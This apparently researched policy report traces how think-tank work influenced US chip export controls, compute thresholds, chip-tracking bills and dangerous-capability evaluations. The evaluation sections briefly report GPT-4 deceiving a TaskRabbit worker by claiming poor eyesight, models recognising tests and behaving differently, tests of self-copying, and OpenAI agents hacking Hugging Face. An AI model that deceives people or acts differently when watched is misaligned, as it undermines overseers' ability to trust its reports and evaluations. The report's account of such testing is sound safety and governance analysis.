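The evidence that CSET's people influenced the rule is unusually direct. CSET authors were among the officials drafting it, and had been for over a year before Biden approved the plan, whereas the memo in the last section's invented example had to reach such officials. Green-Lowe's headcount misses this route into policy. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who worked at neither CSET nor the NSCAI, called them the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

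A comparison of the texts gives a more mixed result.

| Target | Matheny, January 2019 | Flynn, February 2020 | Rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI software | Leave alone | Leave alone | No new limit |
| Chipmaking equipment | Control | Control, as a high priority | Controlled |
| AI chips | Not currently | Not before equipment; narrow limits on users and uses | Controlled for all of China above a set performance |

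The rule followed the published advice on equipment, but it also restricted chips, which both authors had advised against, at least for the time being. Flynn wanted strong equipment controls in place first, but the government introduced both sets of controls at once, before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to equipment controls of their own. Neither author had suggested a performance limit, and the distinctive numbers in the rule, 4,800 and 600, appear to come from the specifications of an Nvidia chip. There is little sign that the rule copied text from CSET, though former CSET staff helped to write it.

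The strongest rival explanation is that the government was already moving towards such controls, regardless of the research. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a list of firms that need a licence to buy American technology. This had little effect, because suppliers said that goods made and shipped abroad weren't American exports. In 2020 the administration closed this loophole with the foreign direct product rule, which allowed it to stop TSMC from selling to Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales by ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines.

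Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau under Biden, gave the earlier officials much of the credit in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. He said the first Trump administration "was on that same path" and described the controls on China as a "continuity of action" between the two administrations. He named Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, whose team had worked to stop the Dutch sales. Estevez has no obvious reason to play down his own administration's achievement, although presenting a policy as bipartisan can help protect it.

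He is right about the legal tools and probably about the equipment. SMIC was already on the blacklist and ASML was already under pressure, so almost any president would very likely have tightened controls somewhat. McGuire also credited the Trump administration. He told The Wire China that his group had realised the supply chain had a chokepoint, and that the administration had shown that the law allowed the government to use it.

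A precedent for the limit on AI chips is harder to find. Trump's officials had acted against named companies, mainly over telecoms and chip production, and the 2015 restriction had covered a few supercomputing sites. When the Trump administration set out to control AI exports, it chose software, announcing licence requirements for satellite-imagery software in January 2020 (Bown, 2020). Denying a whole country the computing power to train advanced AI was a new aim, which CSET's researchers had spent years developing. But the official justification was broader. Buchanan said that it also covered nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the controls made sense even for people who did not believe in very powerful AI.

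The people in charge also influenced where the limit was set. During the 2023 revision, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China. The White House and the three other departments rejected this. A team less interested in computing power might well have accepted it.

The research probably made the most difference to the rule's timing. Without the team, officials might not have thought seriously about AI chips until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The team took about 21 months from Biden's inauguration to complete the rule. At the same pace, a new team starting after ChatGPT's release would have finished in about August 2024, nearly two years after the actual rule. This is only a rough guess, because public alarm might have sped up the work, or heavier lobbying by Nvidia might have slowed it.

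Even a two-year gain was worth less than it sounds, because for the first of those years Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the forbidden chips. Buchanan said he would have liked to use the 2023 measure in 2022 and to act sooner on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Sullivan and the president also deserve some of the credit. Sullivan backed the team when few senior officials were thinking about AI, and the president told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China. CSET can't claim credit for everything its former staff did. Matheny had held senior intelligence posts before founding it and might have entered the White House anyway. The centre's contribution was to pay a group of people to study chips for two years before the jobs became available.

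By this report's standard for dating ideas, the first public statement was Hwang's paper, and the rule came four years and seven months later. Flynn's paper comes closest to a proposal specific enough to carry out, though it covers only the equipment half of the rule and doesn't list the machines. That half was adopted two years and eight months after the paper. Officials seem to have worked out the details of the chip limit inside the government, so no paper by Matheny or Flynn can serve as its starting date. The rule was adopted and became binding on the same day, because a Commerce Department rule has legal force without a new act of Congress.

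Open Philanthropy had hoped for something different. It complained on its grant page that national security officials were often "overly focused on technological superiority", and worried that pursuing it single-mindedly could lead to accidents and arms races. Three and a half years later, former CSET staff were helping to carry out a policy whose stated aim was the largest possible lead. Buchanan defended the lead as a way to gain time, and said the country would get "zero points" if it failed to use that time.

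### The controls after Biden

In December 2024 the Biden administration added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it announced the AI diffusion rule, which limited AI chip exports to most of the world to keep Chinese buyers from getting them through other countries. Countries that had an agreement with the United States, and companies that had passed a security check, could still buy in large numbers if they protected the chips properly.

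Critics thought the rule went too far. In comments collected in The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*, Fast Company's Chris Stokel-Walker found a ban on exports to China reasonable but limits on 120 other countries hard to justify. Nvidia complained of a "regulatory morass". In May 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it had rescinded the rule. Estevez maintained in 2026 that the administration had only stopped enforcing it, and that the text was "still on the books".

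The new administration first tightened the controls on Nvidia's H20. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, had argued that selling the chip to China already broke a restriction on supercomputers. Shortly after the paper was published, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told the company the same thing. The disclosure came so soon that officials had probably reached their view before they could read the paper.

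The ban lasted only a few months. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied him directly. The president also said he might allow sales of a weakened version of the company's next chip. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that even at half strength it would outperform the H100. Khan said that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

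The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, whose score is more than three times the 4,800 limit. Estevez said he wouldn't have permitted it. Officials could license products the rule was meant to stop while leaving it in force, so by 2026 the limits the CSET group had helped write were no longer a reliable guide to what China could buy.

The staff who might have argued against these decisions had mostly gone. In 2025 the administration closed the National Security Council directorate that had played a key role in designing the controls, and the export control bureau lost at least 30 percent of its policy and licensing staff.

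Some in Congress want to tighten the controls with a bill called the Match Act, which would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. Buchanan and others regret not doing this in 2022. Estevez opposes the bill because he thinks that the threat of the rule is useful in negotiations and that allies can be persuaded.

### Did the controls slow China or help its chip industry?

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in hardware. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put China's best chips about five years behind the top of the market. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told lawmakers that Chinese factories could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Estevez adds that Chinese developers say their biggest shortage is computing power. They can link many weaker chips together, but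 this is more complicated, uses more electricity and costs more.

Opponents say China has kept up anyway, and that the controls gave its chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. A spokesperson for Nvidia said in 2025 that the controls had "enriched Huawei" without a single benefit. In April 2026 Huawei said its chips could run the latest model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. But some reports suggest that DeepSeek trained the model on restricted Nvidia chips, which would mean Huawei had not yet replaced Nvidia for training, the harder job.

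Nvidia's sales are inconclusive evidence about the effect of the controls. Its revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 percent to 13 percent only because the company's overall sales grew nearly fivefold. Chinese buyers were spending far more on Nvidia products than before the controls, though on less capable chips than they would have chosen.

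It is also unclear how much the controls contributed to China's effort to make its own chips. In 2014, eight years before the rule, the Chinese government published a plan to lead across the chip supply chain by 2030. Hwang reports that it came with $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private investment. Estevez concludes that China would have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls. The plan shows that the government was already committed, but not that Chinese AI companies would have bought domestic chips if better American ones had been available. Even if a ban doesn't change state policy, it can help Huawei by removing its competitor.

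This is the danger that Matheny described in 2019, and Nvidia's complaint about Huawei is close to his argument against controlling AI chips. Flynn's answer was to restrict chipmaking equipment first, so that Chinese factories couldn't take advantage of the protected market. The government only partly did this. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, told Buchanan that exports of this equipment to China had doubled after the controls. Someone familiar with the equipment makers' lobbying told The Wire China that the companies had persuaded many officials to accept narrow, targeted rules, which let them keep doing a great deal of business in China.

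Enforcement was weak too. Estevez's bureau had about 175 enforcement officers, two of them in mainland China and one in Hong Kong. Estevez doubts that smugglers can bring in enough chips to matter, and is more concerned about Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. The rule didn't forbid this. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* found no controls on Chinese firms using cloud providers inside or outside China.

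China's shortage of advanced chips is good evidence that the controls hindered it. The equipment limits probably contributed more than the chip limits, since Chinese chipmakers can make only limited use of a protected market without the machines. By some measures, Chinese AI models were still close to American ones in 2026. Estevez said that his colleagues had never expected a huge gap and that the controls would lose their value once China could make equivalent chips. On that view, the controls' success depends on how long the shortage lasts, and the sale of H200s to China may shorten it more than anything Huawei has done.

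## Compute thresholds and chip tracking

Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, while compute thresholds put legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing. The White House, the European Union and two American states adopted thresholds between October 2023 and December 2025. Researchers had been writing about the idea since at least early 2023, but two of the best-known papers came out only after officials had settled the first two thresholds, so the policy may be less of a success for strategy research than its quick adoption suggests.

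### Why regulators count operations

Ideally, a regulator would choose which models to supervise by how dangerous they are. But as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains, people often find out what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Developers have to plan their computing in advance, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before training starts.

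Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues inferred in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that heavy use of computing makes dangerous capabilities more likely. They added that computing is expensive, so a company that passes a high threshold can probably afford to comply with the rules. Universities and small firms stay far below it.

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute of a typical language model:

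C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations per token.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta released models of both sizes in 2024.

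The smaller model falls below both of the main legal thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the United States. The larger one is at nearly four times the EU threshold but would need about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the US one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used for frontier models doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2.6 in about eight months.

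### From Shavit's monitoring scheme to the order of October 2023

By early 2023 Jason Matheny had left the White House to run RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. On 8 March he told a Senate committee that the government should consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. This two-sentence suggestion was one of eight in Matheny (2023), *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*.

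In the same month Shavit (2023), a researcher at Harvard, published a much more detailed scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) Shavit asked how governments could check that developers were obeying a rule about large training runs, and proposed three measures:

- Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, which an inspector could retrieve later.
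- Developers would keep records that showed how they had produced the saved model. An inspector might repeat a short stretch of the training and check that it gave the same result.
- Governments would monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips to train a large model.

The first two measures would achieve little without the third, because a developer could hide some of its chips from the inspector. Shavit left consumer devices out of the scheme and tried to let developers prove what they had done without handing over their models or data.

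*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, focused more on which models to regulate. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report them, and some means of enforcement. They suggested several ways to define such models, including a training threshold of, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", but made no definite recommendation and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation. The figure appears in the revised version of 7 November, published eight days after President Biden's executive order, so the order's drafters can't have taken it from that version.

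Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in the White House, made a firmer proposal that was specific enough for officials to carry out. In his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he told a Senate subcommittee on 19 September that developers should meet security requirements for models above 10^26 operations, which he described as several times more than any existing system had used.

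Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans and security measures, identify who held the model's parameters and disclose the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These figures were to apply until the department set its own.

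The order resembles Alstott's proposals, but it demands less.

| Subject | Alstott, September 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Owners report them, secure them and check who is using them | Owners report their location and capacity |
| Models above 10^26 operations | Developers must keep them secure | Developers report how they keep them secure |
| Safety tests | Independent assessment, with the option of holding back an unsafe model | Developers report their own results |

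The definition of a large cluster also differs. Alstott's example was more than 10,000 advanced chips. The order's limit was 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working on 16-bit numbers. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice. The drafters may have started from the limit for models and worked out what size of cluster could reach it.

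### What RAND did

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who opposed the order, described the article in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. According to Cruz, Politico wrote that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which contains the reporting rule. A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help in the days before the president signed the order.

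Cruz's letter is a hostile source, and in it he also accuses the administration of using AI policy to censor Americans. But RAND accepts his main point in its reply, that its staff sent ideas to the people writing the order. They disagree about how much text the staff supplied. Cruz overstates the match when he writes that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, because it turned most of the requirements Alstott proposed for computing into reporting duties.

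The number itself is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who wanted a round limit just above the compute used for the largest existing models would probably have chosen 10^26. Alstott also testified only six weeks before the order, when a draft may already have contained the figure. We can't tell from the dates whether he gave officials the idea or repeated in public what RAND had already told them in private.

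RAND's recommendations probably affected what companies had to report, and perhaps the threshold for reporting. But the order would very likely have been issued without them. ChatGPT had made AI an urgent political subject, and the White House already employed people who thought computing power was central to AI policy, including Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET. Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and CSET, and by Cruz's account it gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI and related risks. So the order is further evidence that one small, well-connected group had influence, but weaker evidence that a paper can persuade officials who have never met its author.

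### The papers that came too late

In December 2023, about six weeks after the order, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that seems equally capable. The EU threshold was low enough to cover models that companies had already released, probably including GPT-4, whereas the higher American threshold initially covered none.

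Supporters of thresholds often cite two papers from 2024. In February, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gave a fuller version of Hwang's 2018 argument for governing AI through hardware. In May, Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended thresholds as a first filter, to be followed by a closer look at what each model can do.

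Both papers came out after the order and the agreement on Article 51, so their publication cannot have caused either limit. The researchers may have advised officials before publishing, but that claim needs its own evidence. The papers could have influenced the state laws, which came much later.

| Date | Research or testimony | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Matheny; Shavit | |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | |
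| September 2023 | Alstott | |
| October 2023 | | Executive Order 14110: 10^26 |
| December 2023 | | EU negotiators agree on 10^25 |
| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues | |
| May 2024 | Heim and Koessler | |
| August 2024 | | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | | President Trump revokes the order |
| September 2025 | | California: 10^26 |
| December 2025 | | New York: 10^26 |

Both states therefore adopted the order's number after the order had been revoked. By then the number had become a convention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor had commissioned, listed it among the main examples of thresholds three months before he signed the California law.

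If Shavit's paper counts as the first public statement of the idea, it took seven months to reach the order and about 16 to reach a law in force, the EU AI Act. Green-Lowe places such work several steps away from changing companies' incentives, though in this case the steps took little time. But no government adopted the more ambitious part of Shavit's scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the existing regimes all rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

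The same paper credits the order with showing that reporting can work, which is generous. GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI* reported that Commerce was still preparing rules months after the order. Few companies, if any, had finished training a model with more than 10^26 operations by the time Trump revoked the order.

### Do thresholds still catch the right models?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because companies keep spending more on computing. GPT-4 was the first known model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament. The Commission could raise it to exempt models that have become ordinary.

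But better algorithms create the opposite problem, since they let developers get the same ability from less computing. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that rate had continued, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. The rate may not hold for dangerous capabilities, but the problem would remain unless the rate were very wrong. *Frontier AI Regulation* anticipated this and suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as models improved on standard tests. The EU, California and New York all chose fixed thresholds instead.

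An early example was DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. By DeepSeek's own results, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on several mathematics and programming tests. The company reported that the underlying model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European limit. R1 would therefore have fallen below a threshold meant to identify the most capable models, though being good at mathematics doesn't make a model dangerous.

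Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, had made the general criticism six months earlier in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between computing and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller ones soon outperformed, including an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Falcon had also used about five times as much computing as Meta's model, by the formula above. Hooker is also a listed author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which states that not all of its authors endorse every claim.

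Defenders, including Heim and Koessler, usually reply that the threshold is only a filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and a closer look clears the model, so the reply works well there. But it's a poor answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody may take a closer look at them. Article 51 partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate such models, provided the Commission notices them.

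Training thresholds also miss the computing a model uses after training. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can let them solve problems they would otherwise fail. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses 1.4 × 10^17 operations. That is about one part in 45 million of its training, too little to matter for any sensible training threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that none attaches a duty to this kind of computing. It concludes that thresholds are still useful for spotting potentially capable models during training but do little to govern what happens afterwards. Some of the improvement, however, comes from extra training in how to reason, which California's law does count towards its limit.

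Developers might also evade a threshold by spreading the work over many sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) says thresholds depend on advanced models needing large clusters that governments can monitor, and on models below the limit not being dangerous. Distributed training weakens the first condition, and better algorithms weaken the second. Biden's order was vulnerable to distributed training because it defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre. A company with ten smaller sites would still have had to report its model, but officials wouldn't have had a cluster report to check it against. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that owners register clusters above a limit on memory as well as speed, and that governments track chips, examine companies' accounts and rely on whistleblowers.

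In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that takes another approach, defining a "covered frontier model" by its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests (Federal Register, 2026). These tests measure one danger directly, as critics of thresholds would prefer. But developers have to train a model before anyone can test it, so the government gets less warning than it did under Biden's order. The scheme is also voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, so it gives the government no power to demand a report.

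### Tracking the chips

Chip monitoring is the part of Shavit's scheme closest to becoming law, though the politicians who support monitoring mainly want to stop chips from being smuggled to China.

One way to find out where a chip is located is to time how long a signal takes to reach it and return. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, which shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another computer nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away.

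Suppose a company in Malaysia says that its chips are in a data centre near Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply in five milliseconds would prove that the chip isn't in Shenzhen, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. A busy network or an indirect cable can also slow the signal, so a reply in 40 milliseconds wouldn't prove that the chip is in Shenzhen. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a device at the approved site. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but that would give inspectors a reason to visit.

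Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, the same month prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also links the bill to a congressional report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling seems to have built more support for the bill than any argument about supervising training runs.

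The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose signals or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company could hide smuggled chips before an inspection it knew was coming. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the department could address it by making inspections random.

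The chip industry's main trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that staff at Nvidia, a member of the group, had told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Soon afterwards, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its chips for government audits.

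By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The measure was not yet law, but it had a good chance of becoming law because Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Matheny had suggested tracking to the Senate three years and nine months earlier.

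## Dangerous-capability evaluations: from proposal to routine test

Supporters of compute thresholds say a threshold only selects models for a closer look. For the most serious risks, that closer look is usually a dangerous-capability evaluation. For example, to find out whether a model can take over a company's computers, testers build a fake company network and tell the model to attack it.

OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders run dangerous-capability evaluations before anyone had published a full proposal for them. Evaluations therefore became company practice unusually fast, but policy papers contributed little to that first step.

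### A simulated break-in, step by step

A complete evaluation has six steps. Testers first define a threat model, a specific account of who might cause harm and how. They choose tasks that represent the stages of that account, try to draw out the AI model's best performance, and score it. They then compare the score with human performance or a danger threshold, and someone makes a decision based on the result.

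In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, published a good example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It describes tests of a new Anthropic model that address the threat of an attacker who already has access to part of a company's network and directs an AI model to take over the rest.

The institute used short puzzles in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. To represent this, the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with finding out what is on the network.

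A model can fail a test because the testers didn't give it a proper chance. The institute gave Mythos Preview explicit instructions to attack, access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate. At 30 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent.

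For comparison, the institute estimated that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours. A company testing its own model more often compares the result with a danger level it defined in advance.

The institute couldn't block the model's release, so its response was modest. It advised organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep good logs, and it began planning harder tests. Because the simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The test didn't establish whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

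### The test came before the paper

Beth Barnes founded ARC Evals in 2022 as a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. The team wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running without human help by earning money, renting computers and copying itself onto them. OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test GPT-4 and Claude before releasing the models more widely. ARC Evals later became an independent organisation, METR.

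OpenAI reported the GPT-4 test when it launched the model on 14 March 2023. Three days later ARC published its own account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), which is now on METR's website. In one exercise GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and pretended to have poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. But ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and surviving on its own.

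This was weak reassurance. ARC called its experiments preliminary and had not tested the final version of GPT-4. It also had not trained the model further on the task, and such training is one of the main ways to bring out an ability that a model doesn't show at first.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the full proposal in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published that May. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the rest included Christiano and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and GovAI. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, political strategy and "self-proliferation", which ARC had tested. It also proposed separate tests of whether a model is inclined to use such capabilities harmfully.

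The paper's most useful contribution was to connect test results with decisions. Under its proposal, a developer would test weaker models before a big training run, test the new model during training, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough. The developer would test again before release, give outside auditors access and report what it found. This was specific enough for a company to carry out, although the paper didn't define how bad a result would have to be to justify a delay or pause.

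It also described how tests could mislead. A model may have abilities that no tester has found. People had been using GPT-3 for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. And a company could train its model to pass, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" reports that ARC had already tested GPT-4 and Claude, so the first adoption by a company came at least two months before the first detailed proposal. The idea could also be dated to 2021, when Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who both co-wrote the paper, argued that governments should monitor what AI systems can do. Counting from then, it reached companies in under two years. Publication dates also don't show some of the exchange between researchers and companies. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in a workshop on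 dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023, a month before OpenAI launched GPT-4.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for risks including biological and cyber ones. Earlier that month Anderljung and colleagues had also called for such tests, but they warned that the methods were immature. The tests were not standardized across models, and a result was not yet strong evidence that a model had the capability in question. Google DeepMind published its first suite of dangerous-capability tests in March 2024, ten months after its staff had helped write the proposal. The suite's lead author, Mary Phuong, had also worked on the proposal.

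### What outside researchers added

ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and survive. OpenAI and a group of outside experts also checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks or buy certain chemicals. Without ARC, only the first test would have been missing.

There is some evidence that ARC's test influenced the July commitments, which list a model's capacity to copy itself among the things companies should look for. To an official worrying about AI in 2023, self-copying was a much less obvious concern than hacking or biological weapons, and ARC had run the best-known test of it four months before. This is fairly strong evidence that ARC's work, or the thinking behind it, affected the content of the commitments. But it doesn't show that the White House needed ARC to ask for commitments, and the item could have come from company staff who shared the worry.

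AI strategy research has a weaker claim than ARC to credit for making these tests routine. ARC Evals did technical research by running experiments on models. The strategy research was the May 2023 proposal, which came after the first tests and had co-authors at three of the companies that would have to carry it out. Without it, those companies would very likely have kept testing. But they might have been slower to agree on what to test for and to accept that a bad result should stop a training run or a release, an idea they later turned into written policies.

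### Models that outgrow the tests

In May 2026 the UK institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two models that each succeed 45 percent of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to finish the institute's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

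The same post, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

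Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends, but the institute can't tell by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it had in the simulated attack. Without that limit, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

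The institute keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones. This makes sense for measuring a trend, but it conflicts with measuring a model's best performance, which is needed to judge how dangerous the model is. METR has the same difficulty with its tests of software work. In May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score gives only a minimum for its ability. Epoch AI found that scores on several cyber benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they hid a large gap between GPT-5.5 and the better version of Mythos Preview. Harder tasks help, but evaluators then have to find out how long experts take to do them. The institute has timed people on over a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

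Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a reassuring result may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

### When a result changes a release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a clear case of a test result affecting a release. OpenAI classifies its models by how much they could help with cyberattacks, and its two highest levels are High and Critical. In the April 2025 version of its policy, Critical meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

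OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Only a small group of testers could use its full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

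The classification changed who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities, but it didn't stop the release. The effect of the tests is also hard to separate from that of bad publicity. Seven weeks before the launch, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After that, OpenAI might have restricted Astra's cyber abilities whatever its evaluations had found.

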